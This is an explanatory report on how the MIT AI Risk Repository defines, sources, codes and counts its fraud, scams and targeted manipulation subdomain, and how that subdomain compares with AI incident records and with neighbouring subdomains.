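# Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation in the MIT AI Risk Repository (subdomain 4.3)

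## What is the AI Risk Repository, and how does a risk come to be filed under 4.3?

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of risks from artificial intelligence. Its makers collected the risks from published documents that classify AI risks, called frameworks, and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 4.3 covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, in which someone uses AI to gain at another person's expense.

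Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology group that studies progress in computing, run the project with colleagues at the University of Queensland. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues presented the first version in *The AI Risk Repository* in August 2024. They published a revised and much enlarged account, also titled *The AI risk repository*, in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026.

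The repository is meant to fix inconsistent vocabulary in writing about AI risk. The same word can refer to different problems. A "privacy" risk, for example, may be a chatbot that repeats somebody's medical records or a system that guesses at traits its users never disclosed. One problem can also have several names. A cloned voice asking for money could appear as impersonation in one document, as a deepfake in another, and as "misuse" in a third. Anyone who wants to know how often frameworks warn about scams first has to decide which of these to count.

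### How a framework gets in

For example, Gabriel and colleagues warn in a 2024 report on the ethics of AI assistants that assistants able to write web code could quickly produce convincing fraudulent websites in bulk. Slattery and colleagues cite that warning in their description of 4.3. Before a risk can be filed there, someone has to find the document it comes from.

The team ran its database search on 4 April 2024, using the Scopus index of academic literature and seven preprint servers, which host papers that have not been through journal review. They looked for English-language documents that combined a term for AI with a word like "taxonomy" or "framework" and a word like "risk" or "harm". Two authors then screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and shows them the records most likely to be relevant first. They had several conditions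 for stopping, including 50 irrelevant records in a row.

One condition failed because the program had ranked one of the pair's four key papers, all of which the process was supposed to find, several thousand places down the list. The pair attributed this to a bug. When they switched to a different ranking model, the missing paper appeared within the first two records. That is reassuring about the second pass but raises some doubt about the first. The team also followed citations in both directions and asked experts, including people who had written accepted documents, what it had missed.

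To qualify, a document had to propose its own structured classification of AI risks that apply across places and industries. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that covered a single sector or tool, only discussed other people's classifications, or were not in English. After registering their research plan, they also decided to exclude documents about only one category of risk, to keep the most relevant material.

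That late addition excludes even a careful taxonomy of AI-enabled scams. Subdomain 4.3 therefore holds what broad surveys of AI risk include about fraud, not the classifications that fraud specialists draw up for their own use. One exception to the test is a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues on risks from interacting AI systems, which was included although the team coded it to just one subdomain. The Gabriel report passes easily because it touches on 16 of the 24 subdomains.

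### From a framework to a record

Five authors copied risks from the accepted documents into a spreadsheet. Each row, or record, contains one risk category or subcategory from a framework, with its description and page number. They stayed as close to the original wording as they could, a practice they took from grounded theory, a tradition in qualitative research that builds concepts from the material and tries not to impose them on it.

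Each heading in a framework therefore counts as one record. Suppose one author has a single category called "fraud and impersonation", and another divides the same risks into fake websites, cloned voices, romance scams and forged documents. The first framework adds one record and the second adds four, even though both authors may be equally worried about these risks.

### Two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues wanted one unified classification but needed two, because the frameworks used two kinds of categories that don't map onto each other. Some frameworks classify risks by how they arise, such as humans creating dangerous AI by mistake, and others by the particular hazard or harm, such as misuse.

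The Causal Taxonomy covers how a risk arises, and it has three parts:

- Entity: whether a human or an AI system makes the decision that causes the risk.
- Intent: whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, which the team takes to mean use by end users rather than just by developers.

Each part has an "Other" option for risks that are unclear or that fit both answers. The fraudulent website would normally be coded as human, intentional and post-deployment, the most common combination in the database, at 18% of all risks in the 2026 text. But coders go by the wording, so if a framework describes assistants producing fake websites without mentioning a scammer, a coder might reasonably choose "AI".

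The Domain Taxonomy sorts records by type of hazard or harm. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Fraud (4.3) is in the fourth domain, along with disinformation and surveillance (4.1) and cyberattacks and weapons (4.2).

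The team built both taxonomies by best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. Reviewers choose the published classification that best suits their purpose and try to code all their material with it. They then look for themes in the material that doesn't fit, add or revise categories accordingly, and code again until the scheme covers everything relevant. This is quicker than building categories from scratch.

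The team started its taxonomy of causes from Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI and revised it over three rounds. They started the taxonomy of domains from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language model risks, which is also where the fraud subdomain comes from. AI system failures, security holes, races between developers and lapses in governance did not fit well into its six areas, so the team added them.

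Slattery and colleagues concede that starting from someone else's scheme influences how reviewers interpret everything that follows. Had they begun with a classification of crimes, for example, fraud and hacking might have ended up in one subdomain. The method shows that the records can be made to fit the present subdomains, but not that the boundaries between them are the right ones.

### Coding a record

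Three authors did the coding, with one person coding each record, and they consulted the rest of the team on some cases. They tried to code each risk as its author had presented it, without guessing what the author might have meant.

The rule with the largest effect on 4.3 is that the coder puts each record in the single most relevant category, and it counts only there. Slattery and colleagues state that their domains are not mutually exclusive. They give the example of a risk about AI-generated disinformation, which could belong under misinformation or under malicious actors. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) confirm the single-category practice in a footnote in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

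A framework's category on deepfakes might cover election propaganda and extortion in the same paragraph. If the coder takes propaganda to be the main point, the category is not filed under 4.3. Any figure for 4.3 therefore counts only the records that one person judged to be mainly about fraud or manipulation. The number that mention either one is probably higher, but nobody can work it out from the subdomain codes.

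Some records do not fit the scheme. In the 2026 text, the team had coded 1,506 of 1,725 records (87%) by domain and 1,480 by cause. Two documents contained no risks that either taxonomy could classify, and the team leaves them out of its domain percentages.

### Versions and counts

The database has grown over four releases. The first row below comes from the 2024 paper. The other rows come from *Repository Update* (2025) by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project that now houses the repository. The figures in the last column come from simple division.

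| Release | Frameworks added | Records added | Records per framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1, August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 18 |
| Version 2, December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 |
| Version 3, April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 67 |
| Version 4, December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 22 |

The frameworks add up to the 74 in the 2026 paper, but the announced additions of records exceed the published total of 1,725 by about 150, so the record counts are only approximate. They still show how much the number of records depends on the way authors divide their subject. Versions 3 and 4 each added nine frameworks, but version 3 added about three times as many records as version 4. A few finely divided documents can therefore change a subdomain's share of records without any change in how many authors worry about it.

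Since the original search, the team has instead relied on suggestions that framework authors and other experts submit through a public form. It received 44 suggestions and accepted 22 between May 2024 and March 2025, then received another 78 and accepted 9 by December 2025. So 31 of the 74 frameworks were added because someone suggested them and they met the criteria. This is a sensible way to keep the database up to date, but it favours documents already known to people who know the project.

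Over the same period, the Domain Taxonomy gained a 24th subdomain, which covers risks from AI systems that interact with each other.

Version 4 still appears to be the latest. In its *Repository Updates* (2024) post, the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned an update for every quarter of 2025, but it released only two. A guide on its site in August 2026 listed no repository update newer than the one from December 2025.

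The totals on the project's pages don't match. In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's home page listed "1,700+" risks from 65 frameworks, while its *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page listed 1,700+ from 74. As late as November 2026, its *About Us* page listed more than 1,600 from more than 65. The 65 looks like a leftover from version 3, since 43, 13 and 9 add up to 65. The figures in the 2026 paper agree with version 4 and are the ones to use.

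Slattery and colleagues number fraud 4.3 and cyberattacks 4.2, in the 2024 text and again in 2026. On the project's risks page, as of June 2026, fraud is 4.2 and cyberattacks are 4.3, so it's safer to search by name.

### What the team has not measured

The main gap, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, is that they have not formally studied whether independent users would reliably put new risks in the same categories. The usual test is inter-rater reliability, which measures how often people agree when they code the same items separately. The team did measure agreement at the screening stage, where two reviewers made the same decision on 21 of 23 trial articles. They give no such figure for the coding of records, and since one person coded each record, there is no second coding to compare. They say that extracting and coding in duplicate would have reduced the risk of bias or error.

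The nearest thing to a test comes from a sister project, which uses a language model to classify reports of real AI incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The page doesn't give the rate at which two experts agree, which makes the comparison less informative. Incident reports are also a different kind of text from the headings of a framework.

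The repository also does not measure how likely or severe any risk is. A record about a student's AI-written essay counts the same as one about a deepfake used for blackmail. The number of records on a risk shows how often authors chose to list it, and they may list it often because it is grave or because it is familiar and easy to think of.

Several of the same researchers have since tried to supply the missing judgement. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate how severe the risks in the 24 subdomains would be over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 5. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This was a three-round Delphi study, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

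If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. Fraud was not among the five it rated most severe. Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Each rating covers a whole subdomain, so plagiarism and voice-clone scams share a single score.

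## What does subdomain 4.3 cover, and which frameworks is it drawn from?

Slattery and colleagues define subdomain 4.3 as using AI systems to "gain a personal advantage over others" by means such as cheating, fraud, scams, blackmail, and targeted manipulation of what people believe or do. Their examples are plagiarism in research or education, impersonating someone for money, and creating humiliating or sexual imagery.

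The word "personal" in the definition separates 4.3 from 4.1 and 4.2. Slattery and colleagues describe 4.1 as manipulation of politics and public opinion, and 4.2 as a way to gain political or strategic advantage or cause mass harm. Someone who clones a voice to steal one family's savings only wants money, so that case belongs in 4.3. The definition is also written for cases where a person uses the AI, so a scam that an AI agent ran on its own initiative would fit it badly. Coders attributed 81% of the records in 4.3 to humans and only 6% to a decision by an AI system.

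The five means are a loose collection. A scam is a kind of fraud, so those two overlap. Blackmail does not require deception, since the secret can be true. Cheating by handing in a chatbot's essay breaks a university's rules but usually no law.

In the 2024 wording, the advantage had to come "through" one of the five listed methods. The 2026 text and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's risks page both put "such as" before the list, so the five are now only examples. A forged invoice or a batch of fake product reviews can therefore go under 4.3 without being matched to one of them.

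### What the long description adds

The supplement to the 2026 paper has a longer description of 4.3, which gives the aim as personal gain at other people's expense through deception and manipulation. A team member wrote the long descriptions from records the team had already coded. The short definition also came after the coding of the first 777 records. Both texts therefore describe what coders had already put in the category, which helps explain why the examples are so varied.

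The citations in the long description show where each example came from:

- Plagiarism comes from three academic reviews, by Cui and colleagues, Hagendorff, and Nah and colleagues. People can't easily tell AI text from human text, so cheating gets easier wherever original thought earns a reward. Slattery and colleagues also worry about researchers who use AI unscrupulously and dilute the quality of scientific writing.
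- Impersonation of a trusted contact comes from the 2021 and 2022 papers by Weidinger and colleagues. A scammer trains a model on someone's speech or writing, then asks that person's friends or relatives for money or sensitive information.
- Sexual imagery made without consent comes from Shelby and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group.

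No document appears in more than one of these groups. The authors do overlap, since Weidinger and colleagues wrote papers in two of them.

### Where the category came from

Most of the subdomain's name comes from a section title in a Google DeepMind paper, "Facilitating fraud, scams and more targeted manipulation". *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) labels this an "anticipated risk", meaning that its likelihood still had to be established, and reserves "observed" for well-documented problems.

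They argued that language models would not make scams much cheaper to send, since mass email already cost next to nothing, but might make scams more effective through more personal messages and longer conversations. Most scams at the time opened with an automated message and switched to a human once the victim replied. A model that could continue the exchange for a few rounds might cut costs by identifying gullible victims before a human had to spend time on them.

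"Targeted manipulation" also had a fairly precise meaning. A model trained on someone's past messages can imitate that person to others, but a manipulator can also try different messages on the model and send the person the one that gets the desired response. Weidinger and colleagues compare this to a known attack on neural networks whose workings are hidden, in which the attacker builds a similar network and looks for ways to fool it that will also work on the original. One of their examples was personalised election messages, which is close to what is now subdomain 4.1.

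They more or less admitted that their evidence was thin by calling the risk "anticipated". They cited a 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues, in which small models trained on a person's chat history predicted that person's replies with some accuracy. An artificial agent could use such predictions to simulate the rest of a conversation and plan what to say. This supports the technique, but the study did not involve scams.

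The 2021 section has one sentence on cheating, about people passing off a model's output as their own work in an exam. It has a little more on fake research papers. Springer and IEEE withdrew 120 computer-generated papers in 2014, and Weidinger and colleagues expected better models to make such papers harder to spot. The section, which is about language models, already grouped scams with academic cheating but did not cover sexual imagery.

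The 2022 version of the taxonomy shortened the heading to "Facilitating fraud, scam, and targeted manipulation" and numbered it 4.3. It was still an anticipated risk. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial website that republishes the repository's records, still shows that label on its *Facilitating fraud, scam and targeted manipulation* page.

Slattery and colleagues used the 2022 taxonomy as the starting point for their best-fit framework synthesis, and their drafts barely changed this category:

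| Stage | Wording of 4.3 |
| --- | --- |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Facilitating fraud, scam, and targeted manipulation |
| After coding 100 records | Use of AI for fraud, scam, and targeted manipulation |
| After coding another 100 | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation |
| After coding the remaining 577 | Same name, with a definition added |

The categories around 4.3 changed much more. Surveillance and censorship, which had been separate, joined disinformation in 4.1, while 4.2 grew from code for cyberattacks to include weapons and mass harm. Subdomain 4.3 kept its name although it came to cover more, and the name doesn't indicate that it includes sexual deepfakes.

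The DeepMind group had changed its own grouping by then. Its 2023 framework has a category called "Fraud", and PromptRiskDB's *Fraud* page gives its description as "Facilitating fraud, cheating, forgery, and impersonation scams". Cheating has moved into the main description and targeted manipulation no longer appears, but the repository still uses the older grouping.

The subdomain's number varies more than its name. The project's risks page numbers it 4.2, which happens to match the order in the 2021 paper, where fraud came right after disinformation and before cyberattacks. Elsewhere, 4.3 is still the usual number. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used it in its incident tracker as of October 2026, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and misuse, uses it when applying the MIT categories.

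### The 27 frameworks

Slattery and colleagues mark 27 of their 74 frameworks as having at least one record in 4.3. They fall roughly into these groups:

- Google researchers: the three papers by Weidinger and colleagues (2021, 2022 and 2023); Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*; Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*; and Shelby and colleagues (2023) on the harms of algorithmic systems.
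- Work for governments, international bodies and standards-setters: Hogenhout (2021) for the United Nations; China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260 (2024); the international AI safety reports led by Bengio (2024 and 2025); and Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) on standards for general-purpose AI.
- Law, policy and advocacy: EPIC (2023); Maham and Küspert (2023) on governing general-purpose AI; G'sell (2024) on regulating generative AI; and Zeng and colleagues (2024) on the risk categories in regulations and company policies.
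- Technical surveys and tests of language models: Zhang and colleagues (2023), who wrote the multiple-choice test SafetyBench; Liu and colleagues (2024); Cui and colleagues (2024); and Anwar and colleagues (2024).
- Other academic papers: Yampolskiy (2016) on pathways to dangerous AI; Nah and colleagues (2023) on ChatGPT; Ferrara (2023) on harmful uses of generative AI; Hagendorff (2024) on the ethics of generative AI; and Habbal and colleagues (2024) on trust, risk and security management.
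- Catalogues of risks and harms: Abercrombie and colleagues (2024); IBM's AI Risk Atlas (2025); and Li and colleagues (2025), who worked from real incidents.

The 27 sources are not all independent of one another. Six come from Google, and some of the same people worked on several of those. The two reports led by Bengio belong to one series. Twenty-three of the 27 sources date from 2023 or later.

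A framework with no records in 4.3 may still mention fraud. The 2024 generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency, has records in 4.1 and 4.2 but none in 4.3. Under the single-category rule, a passing mention of scams in a heading mainly about something else would not be recorded in 4.3.

The frameworks contribute very different numbers of records. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the repository, lists 66 records under 4.3, though its counts may differ from those in the official database. Nearly half of these come from five frameworks: those by Marchal and colleagues, EPIC, Li and colleagues, Abercrombie and colleagues, and Ferrara. The 2021 paper that started the category contributes one record.

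### What individual frameworks contribute

Gabriel and colleagues discuss the tools used in scams as well as the messages, including mass-produced fake websites. They also warn that an assistant that connects to other software could help fraudulent apps target widely used operating systems. These apps could collect card numbers, passwords, contact lists and call logs, which criminals could use for identity theft. The same passage also covers malware and networks of hijacked devices, which seem to fit better under 4.2.

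EPIC focuses on abuse rather than stolen money. PromptRiskDB's *Harassment, Impersonation, and Extortion* page quotes EPIC's description of the category as "intentional, targeted abuse of individuals". Slattery and colleagues also rely on EPIC for the point that even after a deepfake is exposed as fake, its victim may still lose job opportunities, become isolated or face continuing harassment. A scam victim who spots the fake in time may lose nothing, so the two kinds of victim need different help.

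Ferrara organises the subject by type of damage. PromptRiskDB's *Financial and Economic Damage* page shows fraud in the same category as financial loss, market manipulation and other economic harms. Including market manipulation broadens 4.3 in another way. Someone who moves a share price with false rumours seeks personal gain but harms whoever happens to be trading, without singling anyone out.

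The work by Marchal and colleagues provides the strongest evidence that the risk is real. They built their taxonomy from existing literature and about 200 incidents of generative AI misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024. These incidents document misuse that Weidinger and colleagues had only anticipated in 2021. However, reported incidents can't show how common the misuse is, because much of it goes unreported.

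They classify tactics, meaning what the misuser does with the system, and a tactic can be hard to assign to one subdomain. The most common heading in PromptRiskDB's copy of 4.3 is one of theirs, on realistic depictions of human likeness. A realistic fake of a person can be used for scams, blackmail, humiliation or political propaganda, but the coder has to choose a single subdomain for the tactic.

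### Is it one category?

A student who hands in a chatbot's essay gains something, but classmates lose out only when prizes or places are limited. Slattery and colleagues are mainly worried about academic integrity and the student's own intellectual development. The harm to both grows as more students cheat, while each student's advantage over the others shrinks, disappearing if the whole class cheats.

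A sexual deepfake made only to humiliate a former partner fits even less well. If the maker demands money to keep it private, the case is blackmail and clearly belongs in 4.3. Without a demand, the maker gains only satisfaction, and if that counts as a personal advantage, almost any deliberate harm would qualify. The long description avoids this problem by accepting either an intent to cause the victim "social injury" or an intent to manipulate them into doing something. A coder would probably still choose 4.3 because the definition names sexual imagery as an example, even though the case fits the rest of the definition poorly.

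This is a good reason to split the category, and the remedies differ too. Delaying suspicious bank payments does not prevent plagiarism, and supervised exams do not help victims of deepfakes. Some of the sources already separate these harms, and merging them loses that distinction. For example, EPIC has one heading for scams and another for harassment and extortion, and PromptRiskDB lists the scams heading as its own record.

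On the other hand, not all the sources make the distinction. The 2023 DeepMind category lists fraud, cheating, forgery and impersonation scams in one line. If each had its own subdomain, a coder following the single-category rule would have to pick one and drop the rest, so the new counts would look more precise than they were. The counts would also be small. Dividing PromptRiskDB's 66 records four ways gives about 16 each, and a single finely divided framework could make up a large share of one group.

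The records' common cause is a weaker argument for keeping the category. Coders classed 77% of them as intentional acts by humans, but they also classed 75% of the records in 4.2 and 68% of those in 4.1 that way. Human intent is therefore mostly a feature of malicious use in general, and it doesn't show that fraud, plagiarism and sexual deepfakes belong together.

It is probably better to keep 4.3 as a single category and add tags for scams, blackmail, sexual imagery and so on, with more than one tag allowed per record. If anything should move out, it is plagiarism, which fits least well. Most of the other cases involve someone using AI to deceive, coerce or degrade another person, while a student who submits a chatbot's essay is usually just trying to pass the course.

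## How often does the risk appear, in frameworks and in recorded incidents?

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation appear in a little over a third of the repository's frameworks, less often than disinformation or cyberattacks. Among reported incidents, fraud is much more common than either.

### Counting records and counting frameworks

For each subdomain, Slattery and colleagues give the share of database records that coders assigned to it and the share of frameworks with at least one record in it.

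| Subdomain | Records, 2024 | Records, 2026 | Frameworks, 2024 | Frameworks, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 5% | 6% | 41% | 51% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 5% | 54% | 60% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 4% | 5% | 34% | 37% |

The share of records depends heavily on how finely authors divide their subject. In 2026, about 75 of the 1,506 records coded by domain (5%) were in 4.3. If a framework already counted in 4.3 added 30 headings on kinds of scam in a new edition, the share of records would rise to nearly 7%, but the share of frameworks would stay the same. The share of frameworks doesn't reflect how much of each framework covers scams, since one short heading counts as much as a whole chapter.

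Of the three subdomains in domain 4, fraud appears in the smallest share of frameworks in both years. Its share also grew the least, by three percentage points, compared with six for 4.2 and ten for 4.1. But the other two are unusually common, and fraud's 37% is slightly above average, since the average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains (33%). In 2024, fraud had the same share as toxic content and as inequality and job quality.

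Fraud (subdomain 4.3) and cyberattacks and weapons (4.2) each account for 5% of records, or about 75. The fraud records come from 27 frameworks, nearly three per framework, while those on cyberattacks and weapons come from 43, fewer than two per framework. Fewer frameworks cover fraud, but those that do tend to split it into more parts. Rounding can't explain the difference, because 5% means at least 68 records for fraud (2.5 per framework) and at most 82 for cyberattacks and weapons (1.9 per framework).

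The number of records in 4.3 has also grown faster than the number of frameworks. In 2024, the subdomain appears to have had 23 records from 14 frameworks, which fits the coders' split of 87% intentional, 4% unintentional and 9% other. By 2026, the number of frameworks had nearly doubled and the number of records had more than tripled. Much of that growth came from a few documents that split their risks into many entries. Five frameworks supply nearly half of the records in PromptRiskDB's copy of 4.3, and all of them except EPIC's were added after the first release.

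### Checking the 37%

Slattery and colleagues publish a grid with a cross for each subdomain a framework covers, so readers can check their percentages. Under 4.3, 27 frameworks have a cross, which is 36.5% of all 74 frameworks and 37.5% of the 72 with risks that coders could classify by domain.

Neither result matches the printed 37%. The first is slightly under 36.5%, so it rounds down to 36%, and the second would normally round up to 38%. The smaller divisor is the intended one, because the team leaves out the two unclassifiable frameworks. In the 2026 grid, dividing the 43 crosses under 4.2 by 72 gives the printed 60%, but the 36 under 4.1 give exactly 50% instead of the printed 51%. The percentages and the grid may come from slightly different versions of the coding. One framework accounts for about 1.4 percentage points, so these gaps don't affect any comparison between the subdomains.

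In the grid, 13 of the 31 frameworks added since the first release (42%) have a record in 4.3. At the earlier rate, 10 or 11 would have one. The difference of two or three frameworks is weak evidence of growing concern about fraud, especially since some of the additions are not new, such as Everitt and colleagues' 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

### Well-known frameworks with no record in 4.3

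The other 45 classifiable frameworks have no record in 4.3. They include the 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues, the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on testing models for extreme risks, and the 2025 work by Uuk and colleagues on systemic risks from general-purpose AI.

All three are about harm on a very large scale. A scam that empties one family's bank account falls outside that scope, however common such scams are. The lack of a record in 4.3 mostly reflects this scope and doesn't mean that their authors consider fraud unimportant.

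That explanation does not apply to NIST's 2024 generative AI profile, which also covers everyday harms. Its category for obscene, degrading and abusive content includes sexual images of adults made without their consent. The definition of 4.3 gives sexual imagery as an example, so coders could have filed the category there, but they did not. The profile therefore covers at least part of 4.3, but the single-category rule excludes it from the 37%.

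Fraud appears more often in the most-cited frameworks. Slattery and colleagues list the 20 frameworks with the most Google Scholar citations as of November 2025. Ten of them have a record in 4.3, including the top three, and those ten account for about two-thirds of the list's citations. But three of the ten are successive papers by Weidinger and colleagues, and people cite the ten frameworks for many reasons besides fraud.

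The repository excludes frameworks about a single category of risk, which also keeps the figures for 4.3 down. If the team admitted ten specialist taxonomies of fraud with 20 records each, 4.3's share of frameworks would rise to 45%, and its share of records would more than triple to 16%. But the same rule excludes specialist taxonomies of disinformation, malware and every other category of risk. Dropping it altogether might raise or lower 4.3's figures relative to the other subdomains in domain 4, depending on which fields have produced the most taxonomies.

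### What the incident records show

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker uses the same Domain Taxonomy to classify reports in the AI Incident Database. In its resource guide, the initiative advises users to distinguish these reported incidents from predicted risks.

Mylius (2025) introduced the tracker's language-model classifier as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, while he was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Arcola AI now runs the process, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page.

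Three sets of figures are available, one in each row below. The first comes from the AI Incident Database, the second from an older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker (*Risk Classification Overview*), and the third from the tracker's current pages. The percentages and the second row's total are calculated from these sources' figures.

| Source | Incidents sorted | In domain 4 | In 4.3 | 4.3 as a share of all incidents |
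| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | 988 | 283 | 193 | 20% |
| Older tracker page | about 1,200 | 426 | 329 | 27% |
| Current tracker pages | 1,600 | largest domain, no count given | "vast majority" of domain 4 | not given |

The totals seem to differ mainly because the database's page is older. It still describes the 23 subdomains of the 2024 taxonomy and covers far fewer incidents than the tracker. The tracker's makers have also revised the classifier after spot checks, so some older incidents may have moved between categories.

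The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current overview of incidents gives no exact number for 4.3 in its text. At the older share of 27%, 4.3 would contain about 430 of the 1,600 incidents. The real number is probably higher, because the Initiative found that the subdomain's share of annual incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

In the database's figures, fraud ranks second to "lack of capability or robustness" (7.3), which has 253 incidents. Discrimination (1.1) follows with 115, false information (3.1) with 105 and disinformation (4.1) with 84. By the time of the older tracker page, fraud had moved into first place with 329 incidents, more than all of domain 7, which had about 270 (22% of the total).

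### Why the two rankings differ

Frameworks and recorded incidents differ most on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (subdomain 4.2). Sixty per cent of frameworks have a record in 4.2, but it can account for at most six of the 988 incidents in the database's figures, because the other 277 incidents in domain 4 fall under 4.1 and 4.3. For the three years to 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page also attributes most malicious incidents to frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and few to cyberattacks.

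Some of this is expected. People include AI-designed bioweapons in risk frameworks to help prevent them, and an incident database can't include an attack that never happened. A low incident count for 4.2 is therefore no reason to remove it from the frameworks.

Incidents are probably also easier to report when the use of AI is visible. A company whose network has been hacked may never find out whether the attacker used AI, but in a deepfake scam, the fake video or cloned voice is itself the evidence. Making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the AI systems in the tracker's incidents, which is consistent with this explanation.

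Fraud has remained the largest group in more recent additions. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 108 incidents that the database added between November 2025 and January 2026. Impersonation for profit was the largest theme, especially fake investment opportunities. In the next batch, covering February to April, synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud formed the largest category (AI Incident Database, 2026). That batch also had a separate group of cases involving stolen credentials, unauthorised access and similar abuses, so subdomain 4.2 may not stay as small as in the earlier figures.

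### How far the incident counts can be trusted

Misclassification is unlikely to explain fraud's lead within domain 4. The classifier's error rate is uncertain because, according to the tracker's home page, nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. But on the older page, the other two subdomains had only 97 incidents combined. Even if a third of the 329 incidents in 4.3 belonged in one of the others, 4.3 would still be the largest.

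Selective reporting is a bigger problem. The database depends on voluntary submissions from the public and experts. In a TIME article, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) describes a steady rise in incidents such as deepfake-enabled scams. But Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some real incidents, and that not all of those reach the database. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act require developers to report the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities, but an ordinary voice-clone scam is unlikely to qualify.

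The incident count probably overstates the share of public impersonation scams in 4.3 and understates the shares of blackmail and plagiarism. A fake celebrity advertising an investment scheme is public, easy to recognise and newsworthy. Someone who pays a blackmailer to keep a sexual deepfake private has good reason not to tell a reporter, and a student's AI-written essay usually stays between the student and the school.

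The AI Incident Database (2025) notes that many entries cover thousands of separate harmful events, such as those caused by international fraud rings. A ring with thousands of victims may therefore count once, the same as one failed scam attempt. Counting victims instead could make fraud's lead much larger, but the incident totals don't show by how much.

Trends are even harder to interpret. In the older tracker figures, malicious actors were behind 35% of all incidents but 57% of those reported in 2025. This could reflect a real surge in scams, more press interest in deepfakes, or a change in what the editors look for. In another 2025 post, the AI Incident Database said it was expanding its coverage of the Global South, and wider coverage can raise the count even if the number of scams stays the same. The post also described the database's records as a lagging indicator. Some incidents are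 added years late, such as one from 2020 in Atherton's batch.

The database had more than twice as many incidents in 4.3 as in 4.1, even though 4.1 includes political deepfakes, which also attract journalists and are also easy to recognise as AI. Reporting bias would have to favour fraud strongly to produce that gap on its own. It seems more likely that scams are among the most common harmful uses of AI that become public.

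### What frequency leaves out

Neither the framework figures nor the incident figures measure how likely a given person is to be scammed. Measuring that would require counting how many people in a known population, such as a bank's customers or the respondents to a fraud survey, had lost money.

Fraud's percentages can also change for reasons unrelated to fraud. Its share of records falls if new papers add a hundred headings about AI agents, even though concern about fraud hasn't dropped, and its share of incidents rises if people stop reporting chatbot mistakes.

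The incident counts also don't show how much difference AI made. Criminals ran investment scams and impersonated relatives long before they could clone a voice. Some of the 329 incidents would have happened anyway with a human caller or a stolen photograph, while others may have worked only because the fake was convincing. Telling them apart would require comparing how many people similar scams fooled with and without AI, and how much those people lost.

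## Where does 4.3 end and disinformation or cyberattack begin?

An ordinary scam clearly belongs in 4.3. Cases that also involve politics or hacking are harder to classify, because the three subdomains of malicious use overlap and their definitions don't specify which feature of a case should count most.

### What the definitions support

Slattery and colleagues define subdomain 4.1 (disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale) as using AI for large-scale disinformation campaigns, malicious surveillance, or targeted and sophisticated automated censorship and propaganda. The aim is "manipulating political processes, public opinion, and behavior". Subdomain 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm) covers using AI to develop cyber weapons, for example by coding cheaper and more effective malware. It also covers using AI to develop or improve other weapons, such as autonomous or biological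 ones, and to cause mass harm with weapons.

The definition of 4.3 is about personal advantage. Comparing it with disinformation and cyberattack suggests that a coder could tell the three apart by what the perpetrator wants, whom they harm, or whether they deceive people or attack computers.

The text best supports separating these subdomains by the perpetrator's motive. Personal advantage is central to 4.3, while political processes and public opinion are central to 4.1, which covers disinformation. The short definition of 4.2, which covers cyberattacks, doesn't include a motive, but the long description in the paper's supplement begins with political or strategic advantage and harm at scale.

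Even so, the boundary between 4.1 and 4.3 isn't clear. The long description of 4.1 includes disinformation spread for "a financial or political advantage", so a financial motive doesn't rule out 4.1. The word "behavior" in the short definition of 4.1 is also ambiguous. It could mean the public's behaviour or anyone's, and the second reading overlaps with 4.3, which includes targeted manipulation of beliefs or behaviour.

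The repository only partly supports separating 4.3 from 4.1 and 4.2 by whether the victims are chosen individuals or whole populations. The subdomain names fit this distinction, since 4.1 has "at scale", 4.2 has "mass harm" and 4.3 has "targeted". But the definition of 4.1 also contains the word "targeted", and its long description covers microtargeting, which uses personal data to influence individuals. The long description of 4.3 also includes fraudulent websites produced "at scale". Someone who sends the same fake invoice to a million people commits fraud without choosing any of them. It is better to treat scale as typical of 4.1 and 4.2 than as a requirement.

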